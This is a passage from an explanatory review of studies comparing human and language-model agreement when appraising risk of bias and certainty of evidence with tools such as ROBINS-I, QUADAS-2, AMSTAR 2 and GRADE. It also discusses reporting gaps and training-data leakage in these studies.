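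In a letter, Descamps and colleagues report a much larger change between runs. They repeated Kuitunen and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on the same 100 trials. Agreement with the published overall ratings fell from 55% to 30%, and agreement on the randomisation domain fell from 80% to 42%. Descamps and colleagues attribute this to natural fluctuation in the model's answers. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random changes would also correct some wrong ratings, and the 38-point fall on randomisation means that at least 38 ratings changed for the worse. They call the second model both "the same model" and an "updated iteration", so the software behind the name may have changed.

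The original 100 also contained five trials that appeared twice, in two different meta-analyses. GPT-4o gave some of these trials two different ratings, although the published ratings were identical.

### Could a model have seen the answers?

Cochrane reviews publish their ratings with the reasons, and language models may have been trained on these reviews. A model could then score well by recalling a rating instead of appraising the trial. Rose and colleagues consider this a possible reason why GPT-4o did better on randomisation, which reviews rate explicitly, than on the overall rating, which RoB 1 reviews often don't state.

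Leaving the tool's name out of the prompt, as Eisele-Metzger's team did, makes the model less likely to recall published ratings but can't rule it out. A stronger check is to use ratings that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Vidor's study does this because nobody had rated its nine trials with ROBUST-RCT before, although ratings with other tools could still have helped the model. Researchers can also compare a model's results for reviews published before and after its training data end, as long as the two sets are similar in difficulty.

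Two further tests are easy to run. One is to give the model only the trial's title and ask for the rating. If its answers match the published ratings much better than always giving the most common rating would, the model is probably drawing on memory or on clues in the title. The other is to edit the paper, for example by replacing a sound method of concealment with an open list, and see whether the rating changes. A model that relies on memory will tend to keep the published rating.

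Leakage of published ratings into a model's training data would raise agreement, so it cannot explain kappas near 0.1. It is mainly a concern for high scores against old, public ratings, such as GPT-5's kappa of 0.78 on a single Cochrane review from 2023.

### Missing model details and unlocked test sets

Readers often can't tell which of these explanations applies because the studies leave out the necessary details. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Honghao Lai (who also led the optimistic 2024 study), Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, examined 229 studies available by December 2025. These covered 440 tasks, including searching through abstracts and extracting data as well as appraisal.

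The average score for complete reporting was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a study protocol. For example, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues note that the 2024 study does not specify the versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Without the versions, nobody can repeat the test or know whether its results apply to the models now available under the same names.

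The most common omission was failing to report that the test set had been locked, which occurred in 99.8% of tasks. Locking means fixing the test set before starting work on the prompt and leaving it untouched during that work. Otherwise, researchers can fit the prompt to the trials they will later use for scoring. Authors nevertheless described the model as ready for practical use in 47.5% of tasks, though nearly always with qualifications.

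Researchers may have kept their test trials out of prompt tuning without reporting it. Rose's team kept its 25 development trials apart from the 75 test trials. Eisele-Metzger's team excluded its 30 pilot trials and posted its prompts publicly before testing. Both teams found kappas of about 0.2.

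## How reliable is appraisal of other study designs and of systematic reviews?

Reviewers also appraise non-randomised studies, studies of diagnostic tests and systematic reviews, each with its own tools. Both people and models have agreed poorly when using ROBINS-I, the tool Cochrane recommends for non-randomised treatment studies. Agreement is much better with yes-or-no checklists about what a paper reports, but this may be because the items are more factual rather than because of the answer format.

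### What ROBINS-I adds to a trial tool

In a non-randomised study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, so the groups may differ before treatment starts. To deal with this, a reviewer using ROBINS-I first describes a "target trial", an imagined, flawless randomised trial of the same treatments in the same group of people (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study*). As in RoB 2, bias means deviation from the result of this flawless trial. The target trial doesn't have to be feasible or ethical, so a reviewer appraising a study of smoking can imagine a trial that assigns people to smoke.

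The review team also needs a list of confounders, which are factors that predict both the treatment a person gets and how that person fares. Disease severity is a common one. The team should write the list into its protocol with help from specialists. Surgeons, for example, know best which patient characteristics affect the choice of operation. The list depends on the setting. Socio-economic status may be an important confounder where patients pay for care, but not where everyone has access to the treatments.

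Even if a study adjusts for every factor on the list, some confounding can remain. Researchers comparing two blood pressure drugs may have readings from three months before treatment, but not the readings that doctors used to choose between the drugs. The reviewer has to judge how much the remaining confounding matters.

The first version of ROBINS-I has seven domains. Four are similar to domains in RoB 2, and the other three are confounding, selection of participants and classification of interventions. Selection biased studies of folate in pregnancy that included only live births, because both folate and the birth defects it prevents affect whether a pregnancy ends in a live birth. The reviewer rates each domain as low, moderate, serious or critical risk of bias.

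Few review teams report following all of these steps. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues, 2025) examined 492 reviews from the second half of 2022. Only 5 reported a target trial, and 99 (20%) listed important confounders. This makes it harder to score a model against published ratings, because most teams did not report which confounders they had in mind.

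### Human agreement on ROBINS-I

The GRADE Working Group's *Assessing the Reliability of Recently Developed Risk of Bias Tools* (2020) summarises a test by Jeyaraman and colleagues, in which two pairs of reviewers applied ROBINS-I to 44 studies. For the overall rating, chance-corrected agreement (AC1) was 0 within pairs and 0.07 between the pairs' consensus ratings. An uneven mix of ratings does not explain such low AC1 values well. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience and took an average of 48 minutes per study.

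The same team then wrote shorter guidance for these topics, trained the reviewers and had them rate the studies again. The GRADE Working Group's *Reliability of Risk of Bias Assessments of Non-randomized Studies Improves* (2021) reports that agreement on the overall rating rose from "poor" to "fair" within pairs, and from "poor" to "near perfect" between pairs. Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues' *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability* reports that the average time fell to 36 minutes. In one domain, classification of interventions, agreement within pairs fell from "moderate" to "slight".

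Individual reviewers still differed quite often, but after discussion both pairs reached nearly the same overall ratings. Both pairs had the same guidance, so a team without it might not have agreed with them. There was also no untrained comparison group, and the reviewers were seeing the studies for the second time. The GRADE Working Group notes that first and second ratings correlated poorly and takes this as a sign that training had an effect beyond simple learning, but practice can also change ratings.

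The second version of ROBINS-I, released in November 2024, added rules that turn answers to the signalling questions into proposed ratings, and split some answers into a "strong" and a "weak" yes or no (ROBINS-I V2 development group, 2024). The November 2025 text of the tool, *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), also tells assessors to agree on the target trial before they work separately. That should reduce disagreement within a team, though two teams can still specify different target trials. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* states that the changes should make ratings more reliable. RoB 2 has similar rules but low kappas, which is a reason for caution.

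### Models on ROBINS-I

In an early test, Hasan, Saadi and colleagues (2024) found in *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews* that GPT-4 gave the same overall rating as human reviewers for 61% of studies. Kendall's coefficient, which accounts for the order of the rating levels and is 1 for complete agreement, was 0.35. They concluded that a model still needed to work alongside an independent human reviewer.

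Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) ran a larger test that was more favourable to the models. They took 171 studies that two human teams had rated independently and kept only the domain ratings on which the teams agreed, which were presumably the clearer cases. Claude, Gemini and GPT each rated every study twice, working through ROBINS-I in structured steps. The researchers compared a model's rating with the human rating only where its two runs gave the same answer, which excluded the models' unstable answers.

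| Model | Same rating in both runs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79.5% to 98.0% | 14.4% to 68.5% |
| Gemini | 76.7% to 100% | 79.6% on deviations from interventions, 40.0% overall |
| GPT | 70.9% to 95.6% | 14.3% on selection, 62.8% on measurement, 23.0% overall |

Claude nearly always repeated its ratings but often disagreed with ratings that two human teams agreed on. Picking one of the four levels at random would match the human ratings 25% of the time, so agreement of 14% suggests a model was consistently applying a different rule rather than guessing. Clearer rules in the prompt might correct this, but that would need a separate test.

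The AC1 values in this study are hard to interpret. For Gemini's overall ratings, AC1 is 0.67 but raw agreement is only 40%. Ordinary AC1 can't be higher than raw agreement, so either the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, as AC2 does, or the figure is wrong. If they gave partial credit, many of Gemini's disagreements must have been only one level apart.

GPT's 23% is far below the 61% that Hasan's team found, but the studies used different samples and methods, so the difference doesn't show that GPT models have become worse at the task. Wang and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models cannot reliably apply ROBINS-I.

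### Cohort studies and the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale

A cohort study follows groups of people over time, for example smokers and non-smokers. Many reviewers appraise such studies with the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, a short checklist that treats confounding much more simply than ROBINS-I. *Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I* compares the two tools and explains that a reviewer using the scale checks whether the study controlled for the most important factor and for an additional one. Unlike ROBINS-I, the scale does not require the reviewer to describe a target trial.

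People seem to agree better when they use this kind of tool. In *Inter-rater reliability of risk of bias tools for non-randomized studies* (Kalaycioglu, Rioux and colleagues, 2023), six raters judged the risk of bias in 30 studies of exposures, such as smoking, as low, intermediate or high. The intraclass correlation, which gives partial credit for close ratings much as weighted kappa does, was between 0.61 and 0.80 for the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale. This correlation is not comparable with the AC1 values for ROBINS-I. Tools from the American Academy of Neurology, which have fewer and simpler criteria, had the highest agreement as a group, with a correlation above 0.80. The raters' agreement with the academy's own ratings was only moderate, so here too people agreed better within a group than with outsiders.

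*Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 30 cohort studies from Cochrane reviews. It used a modified Newcastle–Ottawa Scale with eight items and merged the four possible answers into low and high risk. All three models were correct about 81% to 83% of the time, but they made different kinds of mistakes.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Moonshot-v1-128k |
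|---|---|---|---|
| All items, correct | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Adjustment for other variables, correct | 92% | 82% | 77% |
| Similarity of other treatments, correct | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| Population selection, share of high-risk ratings found | 55% | 54% | 92% |
| Prognostic factors, share of high-risk ratings found | 45% | 50% | 90% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 missed about half of the problems with population selection and prognostic factors. Moonshot found most of them, but it also raised more false alarms about prognostic factors (75% specificity, compared with 100% for GPT-4o). A team that wants a model to flag weak studies would probably prefer Moonshot, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

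The accuracy figures may be too high because the models' answers could have influenced the expert ratings used as the reference standard. Three experts rated the studies, but they finalized their ratings only after comparing the models' answers with those in the Cochrane reviews and rereading the studies where the two differed.

### Diagnostic accuracy studies and QUADAS-2

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a test with an established method of diagnosing the disease. A reviewer using QUADAS-2 considers problems that do not arise in treatment trials, such as whether the people reading the test under study already knew the result of the established one, whether the researchers fixed the threshold for a positive result in advance, and whether the two tests were done close enough together that the disease had not changed.

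*Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on ten articles, with 11 signalling questions for each. Two human experts agreed on the correct answers. A model's answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, a stricter standard than most studies of trials use. The models averaged 73%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lowest at 67%. The study used only one pair of experts, so it can't show how a second human team would have scored on the same questions.

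The study's list of reasoning errors is more informative than the percentages. When some articles stated that whoever read the established test did not know the new test's result, a model concluded that the reverse was also true. Models also relied on single words, taking "cross-sectional" as evidence that the two tests were done close together in time and "standardized" as evidence that a clinical history was an accurate way to diagnose the disease. ChatGPT seems to have made a similar mistake with the word "random" in the 2024 study of trials.

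Other errors came from a lack of medical or practical judgement. Some models did not flag a problem when researchers excluded patients with poor-quality images, although this makes a test look more accurate than it would be in an ordinary clinic. Others treated a test as accurate because doctors use it widely or a guideline recommends it.

### Systematic reviews: AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS

Guideline panels often rely on existing systematic reviews, so they need to know how well the reviewers worked. The 16 items in AMSTAR 2, such as whether the reviewers registered their plan and searched widely enough, lead to a rating of confidence in the review's results. The 24 items in ROBIS lead to a rating of the review's risk of bias. *Quality and risk of bias appraisals of systematic reviews are inconsistent* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2020) compared both tools with the original AMSTAR, using 30 reviews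 and raters at three centres. In the table, "good agreement" means at least "substantial" agreement.

| | AMSTAR | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with good agreement between individual raters | 8 of 11 | 9 of 16 | 12 of 24 |
| Items with good agreement between centres | 6 of 11 | 12 of 16 | 7 of 24 |
| AC1 between centres, overall rating | – | 0.58 to 0.74 | −0.21 to 0.56 |
| Median time to rate a review | 16 minutes | 20 minutes | 29 minutes |
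| Median time to reach consensus | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |

The centres' consensus ratings matched on more AMSTAR 2 items than individual ratings did. Discussion took twice as long with ROBIS, and the centres still matched on fewer items.

Language models also did better with AMSTAR 2. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen with human experts on 20 reviews. Gemini was the most accurate with both tools, at 70% for AMSTAR 2 and 58% for ROBIS. Some of the chatbots were too lenient. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, describes two studies in which models were also more lenient than people when appraising treatment guidelines. The models gave higher scores and tended to assume that a guideline met a criterion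 when the guideline gave no details.

A specially trained model scored much higher on a different checklist. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality*, Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) used ReMarQ, which has 27 yes-or-no items on the methods a review reports. They trained GPT-3.5 on 300 reviews that people had rated, then tested it on 100 others. It matched human reviewers on 96.5% of answers, with an average κ of 0.90.

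This model also rated the same set of reviews 60 times. It gave the same answers every time on 18 of the 27 items, and only 11% of the reviews received any inconsistent answers. Most tests of trial appraisal used two or three runs, so this is unusually strong evidence of consistency. The result applies to a trained model and a checklist of reported methods, and may not hold for a general chatbot using AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS.

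Some researchers already leave AMSTAR 2 ratings to a model, although *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* found that models working alone appraised evidence less accurately than people. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, a review of existing reviews, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the data and rated the quality of each review in a single step.

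### Do yes-or-no items produce better agreement?

The high κ with ReMarQ suggests they might. But ReMarQ differs from ROBINS-I in subject as well as answer format, and the model had seen 300 rated examples. A fairer comparison keeps the papers and questions the same and changes only the scale.

*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* compared a model's ratings of 110 papers with human reviewers' ratings on the 26 items of a reporting checklist. On a graded scale, agreement (κ) on single items ranged from −0.07 to 0.43. Converting the same ratings to yes or no raised the highest κ to 0.76, but only 8 of the 26 items reached "moderate" agreement or better.

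This shows that a coarser scale can hide disagreements, not that the model or the reviewers would judge more consistently with only two options. The number of disagreements hidden also depends on which levels are merged. Kanukula and colleagues (2024) had pairs of reviewers judge the risk of bias from missing evidence in 42 meta-analyses of nutrition research. In the most common disagreement, one pair chose "some concerns" and the other "high". Merging those two levels would turn all of these cases into agreements, while merging "some concerns" with "low" would leave them as disagreements.

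An item's subject seems to affect accuracy at least as much as its answer format. Models got more than a quarter of the QUADAS-2 questions wrong, even though the answers are just "yes", "no" and "unclear". *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* tested the more recent ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 rheumatology articles, using a reporting checklist for observational studies. Overall agreement among the models, a human panel and the articles' own authors was 85%. The models matched all the human reviewers on standard formatting items but did worse on complex items about methods, where AC1 for some pairs of raters was negative.

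Models may also agree more closely with human raters when a tool has clear rules for choosing an answer. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 with human raters on CASP, PEDro, AMSTAR 2 and RoB 2. The models' ratings were closest to the human ratings on CASP and PEDro, two checklists with well-defined criteria, and differed more on average across all four tools. The tools also cover different subjects, so the closer match on CASP and PEDro could be due to easier questions rather than clearer rules.

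An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning human and model raters to answer either a yes-or-no or a graded version of the same questions about the same papers. The researchers would need to write equally clear criteria for both versions. They would also need to convert the graded answers to yes or no before comparing agreement, because raters with only two options have fewer ways to disagree.

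## How reliably do people and models rate the certainty of a body of evidence?

Trained people agree much better on the certainty of evidence when they use GRADE than when they go by impression, but agreement on the overall rating has still ranged from slight to substantial. Many disagreements come from choices that GRADE leaves to the reviewer, such as how large an effect has to be before it matters. Researchers have tested language models on this task far less often than on risk of bias. In the most direct test, a single GPT-4.1 agent matched the published rating 69% of the time, and a system that combined several agents with a human expert matched it 86% of the time.

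### One rating, worked through

Suppose a review team finds eight randomised trials of a drug meant to prevent strokes. Without the drug, 100 in every 1,000 people have a stroke. The risk ratio (the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it) is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.94. GRADE users express effects in absolute terms, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains, so the team multiplies the baseline risk by the ratio and gets 80 strokes per 1,000 people. This is 20 fewer than without the drug, with a confidence interval from 32 fewer to 6 fewer.

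Whether this estimate is precise enough depends on the smallest effect that the team thinks would matter to patients.

| Smallest effect that matters | Does the interval cross it? | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Any reduction at all | No | None |
| 5 fewer strokes per 1,000 | No | None |
| 10 fewer strokes per 1,000 | Yes | Down one level |

With a threshold of 10, the true effect could be large enough to matter (32 fewer) or too small (6 fewer), so the team lowers the rating. The trial data are the same in all three rows. The rating also depends on baseline risk. In people with half that risk, the same ratio gives 10 fewer strokes per 1,000, with an interval from 16 to 3 fewer, which crosses even the threshold of 5.

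The other four reasons to lower the rating also combine facts with choices.

| Reason | Facts in the invented example | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Three high-risk trials supply 45% of the weight | Do these trials dominate the evidence, and do their results differ importantly from the rest? |
| Inconsistency | The trials' estimates range from 5 to 40 fewer strokes | Is this spread large enough to matter? |
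| Indirectness | Most participants were under 75, but many patients are older | Would the drug work as well in older people? |
| Publication bias | The manufacturer paid for five of the eight trials | Are unfavourable trials missing? |

The last decision may require a search for unpublished trials. The others depend partly on medical knowledge and partly on thresholds the team has to set.

A judgement about one reason for rating down certainty can also affect another. Suppose the five better trials have a risk ratio of 0.84 (16 fewer strokes) and the three trials at high risk of bias have a risk ratio of 0.75 (25 fewer). Under Core GRADE, the simplified version from 2025, a team that considers this difference important uses only the better trials. Excluding the other three removes 45% of the weight and widens the interval to about 0.68 to 1.04, or from 32 fewer strokes to 4 more, so the evidence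 is imprecise whichever threshold the team chose.

A reviewer who makes every choice leniently would rate this evidence high. A reviewer who keeps all eight trials but lowers the rating one level each for risk of bias, inconsistency and imprecision would rate it very low. Two reviewers could also both rate it moderate for different reasons, one lowering it a level only for imprecision and the other only for indirectness.

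### Agreement between people

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, each person recorded an overall impression of the evidence and then rated it with GRADE. The reliability coefficient for two raters, which is 1 for complete agreement, rose from 0.31 for impressions to 0.66 for GRADE ratings among the students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the Working Group members. Because everyone used GRADE second, some of the gain may come from looking at the evidence again.

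The coefficient was higher still for three raters (0.74 to 0.80) and four (0.79 to 0.84). Adding people doesn't make any two of them agree more, so these figures probably describe the reliability of several people's average rating. The usual formula for this is:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one person's rating. The figures for two raters imply an r of about 0.49 for the students and 0.56 for the members. With these values, the formula reproduces the figures for three and four raters almost exactly, although the abstract lists the two groups in the opposite order for those figures. The reliability of one person's rating is therefore probably lower than 0.66 or 0.72. Mustafa and colleagues also had randomly formed pairs agree on joint ratings, which did not improve reliability.

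Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Four researchers with years of experience in systematic reviews but no formal training in GRADE worked in pairs on three reviews from their own centre. The table shows κ where the researchers calculated it and the percentage of matching ratings where they did not.

| | Bronchiolitis (51 ratings) | Shoulder tendon tears (24 ratings) | Pain after hip fracture (36 ratings) |
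|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| **Overall certainty** | **0.44** | **58%** | **0.18** |

The figures of 33%, 41% and 58% come from cases where one reviewer gave every item the same rating. In such cases κ is exactly 0, because observed agreement equals chance agreement. When both reviewers gave every item the same rating, κ is undefined.

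Agreement on precision was low in all three reviews. The reviewers found it critical to set a threshold for an important effect in advance, but systematic reviews did not usually do this, and some clinical fields had no accepted threshold. Some outcomes had no meta-analysis, and therefore no single confidence interval to compare with a threshold. The reviewers were also unsure how to judge a result that showed *no* important difference.

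Agreement was better on consistency, for which raters had a rough numerical guide in I², an estimate of how much of the variation between trial results goes beyond chance. They usually called results consistent if I² was below 20% and inconsistent if it was above 50%, and used judgement in between.

The reviewers also disagreed about the bottom of the scale, in a way that more careful reading would not resolve. Some thought that evidence from even one study should be rated at least "low", and reserved "very low" for outcomes with no evidence.

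### A structured aid

In *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) tested SAQAT, a tool in which the user answers a checklist about a meta-analysis and a statistical model turns the answers into a probability for each GRADE rating. Two of the researchers independently used it on 28 meta-analyses. For another 15, a researcher who had never used GRADE applied SAQAT, while a long-standing member of the GRADE Working Group rated the same evidence without it. The table gives weighted kappa, or the number of matching ratings where the researchers could not estimate kappa.

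| | Two SAQAT users | SAQAT and expert, original settings | SAQAT and expert, revised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Inconsistency | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Imprecision | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Indirectness | 0.69 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Publication bias | 0.63 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| **Overall certainty** | **0.79** | **0.11** | **0.35** |

SAQAT made its users' ratings consistent with each other, but they often differed from the expert's. At first, 12 of the 15 overall ratings differed, and SAQAT's was usually lower. After the researchers changed how the tool handled inconsistency and unclear reporting, seven differed. The resulting κ of 0.35 for agreement with the expert is probably optimistic, because the researchers tested the new settings on the same 15 meta-analyses that had prompted the changes. It is also very imprecise, with a confidence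 interval from −0.09 to 0.87.

Part of the gap arises because SAQAT counts small probabilities of a serious problem in the overall rating, while the expert mostly left them out. Suppose each of the five reasons for lowering the rating has an independent 25% chance of being a serious problem. A reviewer who lowers the rating only for problems that are more likely than not would rate the evidence high. Yet the chance that there is no serious problem is only 24% (0.75^5), so the expert's approach isn't obviously better.

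### Why the studies disagree about GRADE

Training is one likely reason, since Mustafa's raters completed two exercises and Hartling's had only read the guidance. The evidence also differed. Mustafa's team studied quantitative syntheses, whereas Hartling's reviewers had to rate outcomes that had no meta-analysis and, in two of the three reviews, non-randomised studies. The reviewers did not know, for instance, how to convert a Newcastle–Ottawa score between 0 and 9 into one of three levels of risk of bias.

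The studies use different statistics, which makes their results look further apart than they are. Mustafa's coefficients seem to describe the reliability of two raters' average rating. Llewellyn's kappas use squared weights, which on a four-level scale give two ratings one step apart 89% of the credit for an exact match. Hartling's team reports kappa without saying whether it is weighted.

Studies also differ in what they include under each reason. Hartling's reviewers agreed completely on directness in two reviews, but left out the question of whether the results apply to other patients. The two SAQAT users answered that question and agreed very little on it. Their overall ratings for indirectness still matched well, because SAQAT gives more weight to whether a trial measured a stand-in for the real outcome, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

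*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Thornton and colleagues that found nearly the reverse of Hartling's pattern. Professional reviewers were most consistent on imprecision and risk of bias, while indirectness required the most judgement. Low agreement on imprecision is therefore not inevitable. Once a team has fixed the threshold and the baseline risk, checking whether an interval crosses the threshold takes only arithmetic.

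### Automated ratings before language models

Šuster and colleagues trained a system called EvidenceGRADEr on 13,440 ratings from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. It predicts both the overall rating and the reasons for lowering it. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (P, also called precision) and sensitivity (R, also called recall):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

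| Task | F1 |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 0.75 |
| Inconsistency, indirectness, publication bias | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Overall rating, four levels | 0.50 |
| Overall rating, two levels | 0.74 |

The system did worst on the three reasons that reviewers gave least often. Šuster and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to this rarity, which left the system few examples to learn from. Rarity also lowers F1 directly. A system that always flags a problem scores 0.75 if the problem is present in 60% of cases, but 0.18 if it is present in 10%. The gap between the system's scores of 0.75 and 0.3 therefore overstates how much better it was at recognising imprecision.

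EvidenceGRADEr's inputs included each review's abstract and conclusions, which reviewers normally write after grading the evidence. Its scores may therefore be higher than a team could expect if it used the system before writing up its findings.

URSE, a system from 2025, uses a fixed algorithm to apply an adapted form of GRADE. The algorithm relies on measures that software can count or look up: the number of participants for imprecision, I² for inconsistency, and an AMSTAR score for the quality of the review itself. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compares URSE's ratings with those of human reviewers for 115 Cochrane reviews. The ratings matched 63.2% of the time (κ = 0.44).

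URSE was 97% accurate on the number of participants, 90% on I², 98% on the AMSTAR score and 73% on risk of bias. If errors on these four items were independent, all four would be right for about 62% of reviews, close to the observed 63.2%. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that better risk-of-bias ratings would help most. URSE rates imprecision by counting participants instead of using the smallest important effect, so in the stroke example it would give the same rating whether patients cared about 5 fewer strokes or 10.

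Few other tools address certainty. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a scoping review with a search up to February 2025, covers 20 studies of 12 tools. Nearly half of the studies are about RobotReviewer, which assesses risk of bias, and only two are about GRADE. One of those two describes EvidenceGRADEr, and the other describes GRADEpro, software that helps people record their ratings and produce summary tables.

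### Tests of language models

The most direct test is in *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of a system that drafts treatment guidelines. The study used 12 datasets from eye-care guidelines by NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England's health service. Language-model agents graded 300 sets of evidence, and an expert checked the cases where the agents' grades differed. The final ratings matched NICE's for 86% of the evidence. Agreement was 92% for imprecision, 90% for indirectness, 89% for inconsistency and 83% for risk of bias.

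A GPT-4.1 agent working alone matched 69% of the overall ratings and 70% of those for risk of bias. The overall figure was 17 percentage points higher with an expert and parallel agents, but the researchers removed both at once, so the difference can't be attributed to the expert alone. The expert spent about five minutes on each dataset, which contained 25 sets of evidence on average. According to Šuster and colleagues, professional reviewers need a median of 30 minutes for a single outcome, though that probably includes work that GUIDE's agents did in earlier steps.

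Some of GUIDE's correct overall ratings must have rested on a wrong risk-of-bias rating, which a guideline panel that sees only the overall rating would not notice. Agreement was about 3 percentage points higher for the overall rating than for risk of bias, so for at least that share of the evidence, the overall rating matched even though the risk-of-bias rating did not. This can happen when one error cancels another, or when the evidence is already rated "very low" and cannot be downgraded further.

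These results may not carry over to a new review. Each step started from NICE's own materials, so mistakes in finding studies or extracting data could not affect the grading. Percentage agreement also includes agreement by chance. The models may have seen the guidelines in training, although the researchers report that the whole system also performed well on six datasets released after the model's training cutoff.

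*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) instead tested whether a model correctly conveys the certainty of evidence it has looked up. Four open-weight models searched the literature to answer 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Each answer had to state a GRADE rating and use matching words, such as "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. Another language model marked the answers against criteria that Gumus had drafted and physicians were still reviewing.

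When the models could find the Cochrane review itself, which contained the correct rating, they scored between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. Their most common mistake was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence, in 19% to 33% of answers depending on the model. The wording was too strong in 78% of these cases, so roughly a fifth of all answers overstated how certain the evidence was.

In a harder version, Gumus hid the reviews and limited the search to studies available when the Cochrane authors did their search. Scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. These scores also cover the direction and size of the effect, harms and citations, so they don't measure grading alone. The criterion for the GRADE rating is also lenient. It accepts an answer one level too high or too low, so a model that always answered "moderate" would meet it on 55 of the 65 questions.

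Models do worse when they have no evidence to read. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) gave 22 open-weight models single sentences about treatments and asked how strong the evidence was for each. Their answers were no better than chance. This is a poor test of GRADE, since 96% of the graded claims came from single trials ranked by an automated risk-of-bias score. But it suggests that a chatbot's answer about how well supported a medical claim is may be unreliable when the user doesn't supply the studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang, 2025) similarly describes GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as moderately able to reason about the quality of evidence when given relevant context.

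### Fixed rules or free judgement?

*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of GRADErater, the GRADE Working Group's official tool for rating certainty. The first version, which is available online, uses decision rules for each reason to change a certainty rating. The developers took these rules from official GRADE sources and had GRADE experts validate them. They are now evaluating the rules and the user interface, after which the Working Group will consider whether to approve a revised version. Human oversight is one of the tool's principles, and features based on generative AI are to come later. The article presents methods and plans, so there are no results yet on how often GRADErater's ratings match people's.

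A fixed rule always gives the same rating for the same inputs, and people can see why. When SAQAT turned out to have penalized inconsistency too heavily, its developers could find the setting responsible and change it. A model judging freely may give different ratings on different runs, and its stated reasons may not explain the rating. But a model can consider things the rule's author did not foresee. The expert in the SAQAT study once lowered a rating because of knowledge about the treatment that the checklist could not supply. Rules can also give different ratings to results that are practically the same, such as I² values of 49% and 51% when the limit is 50%.

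The available figures can't show which approach is more accurate, because URSE and the single GPT-4.1 agent rated different evidence against different reference standards, and URSE used an adapted form of GRADE. URSE matched 63% of ratings and the GPT-4.1 agent matched 69%. Agreement with human reviewers also doesn't establish that a rating is right, for instance that later trials will confirm results that reviewers rated as high certainty.

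Both approaches need the same decisions from people. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) says a reviewer has to specify several things before an AI tool can rate certainty, including the source of the baseline risk, the smallest important difference for every outcome, the statistical model, the subgroups to examine, and the point at which high-risk studies dominate the evidence. Guyatt, whose group is developing such a tool for Core GRADE, expects to need "major human input" from someone who understands the method well. If a prompt leaves these choices out, the model has to make them itself, and a reader may not be able to tell which threshold it used.

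This suggests a division of work in which people set the thresholds, a language model extracts the numbers and drafts an argument about indirectness, and ordinary software applies the rules. Huang and colleagues' results with RoB 2 support not having the model apply the rules, since agreement improved when the researchers did so instead. Extraction still needs checking. In GUIDE, two agents extracted the data in parallel and an expert reviewed any differences, which left an error rate of 2%. All the remaining errors were numbers that both agents had missed, so the expert had no difference to review.

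## When does a judgement need information that is not in the paper?

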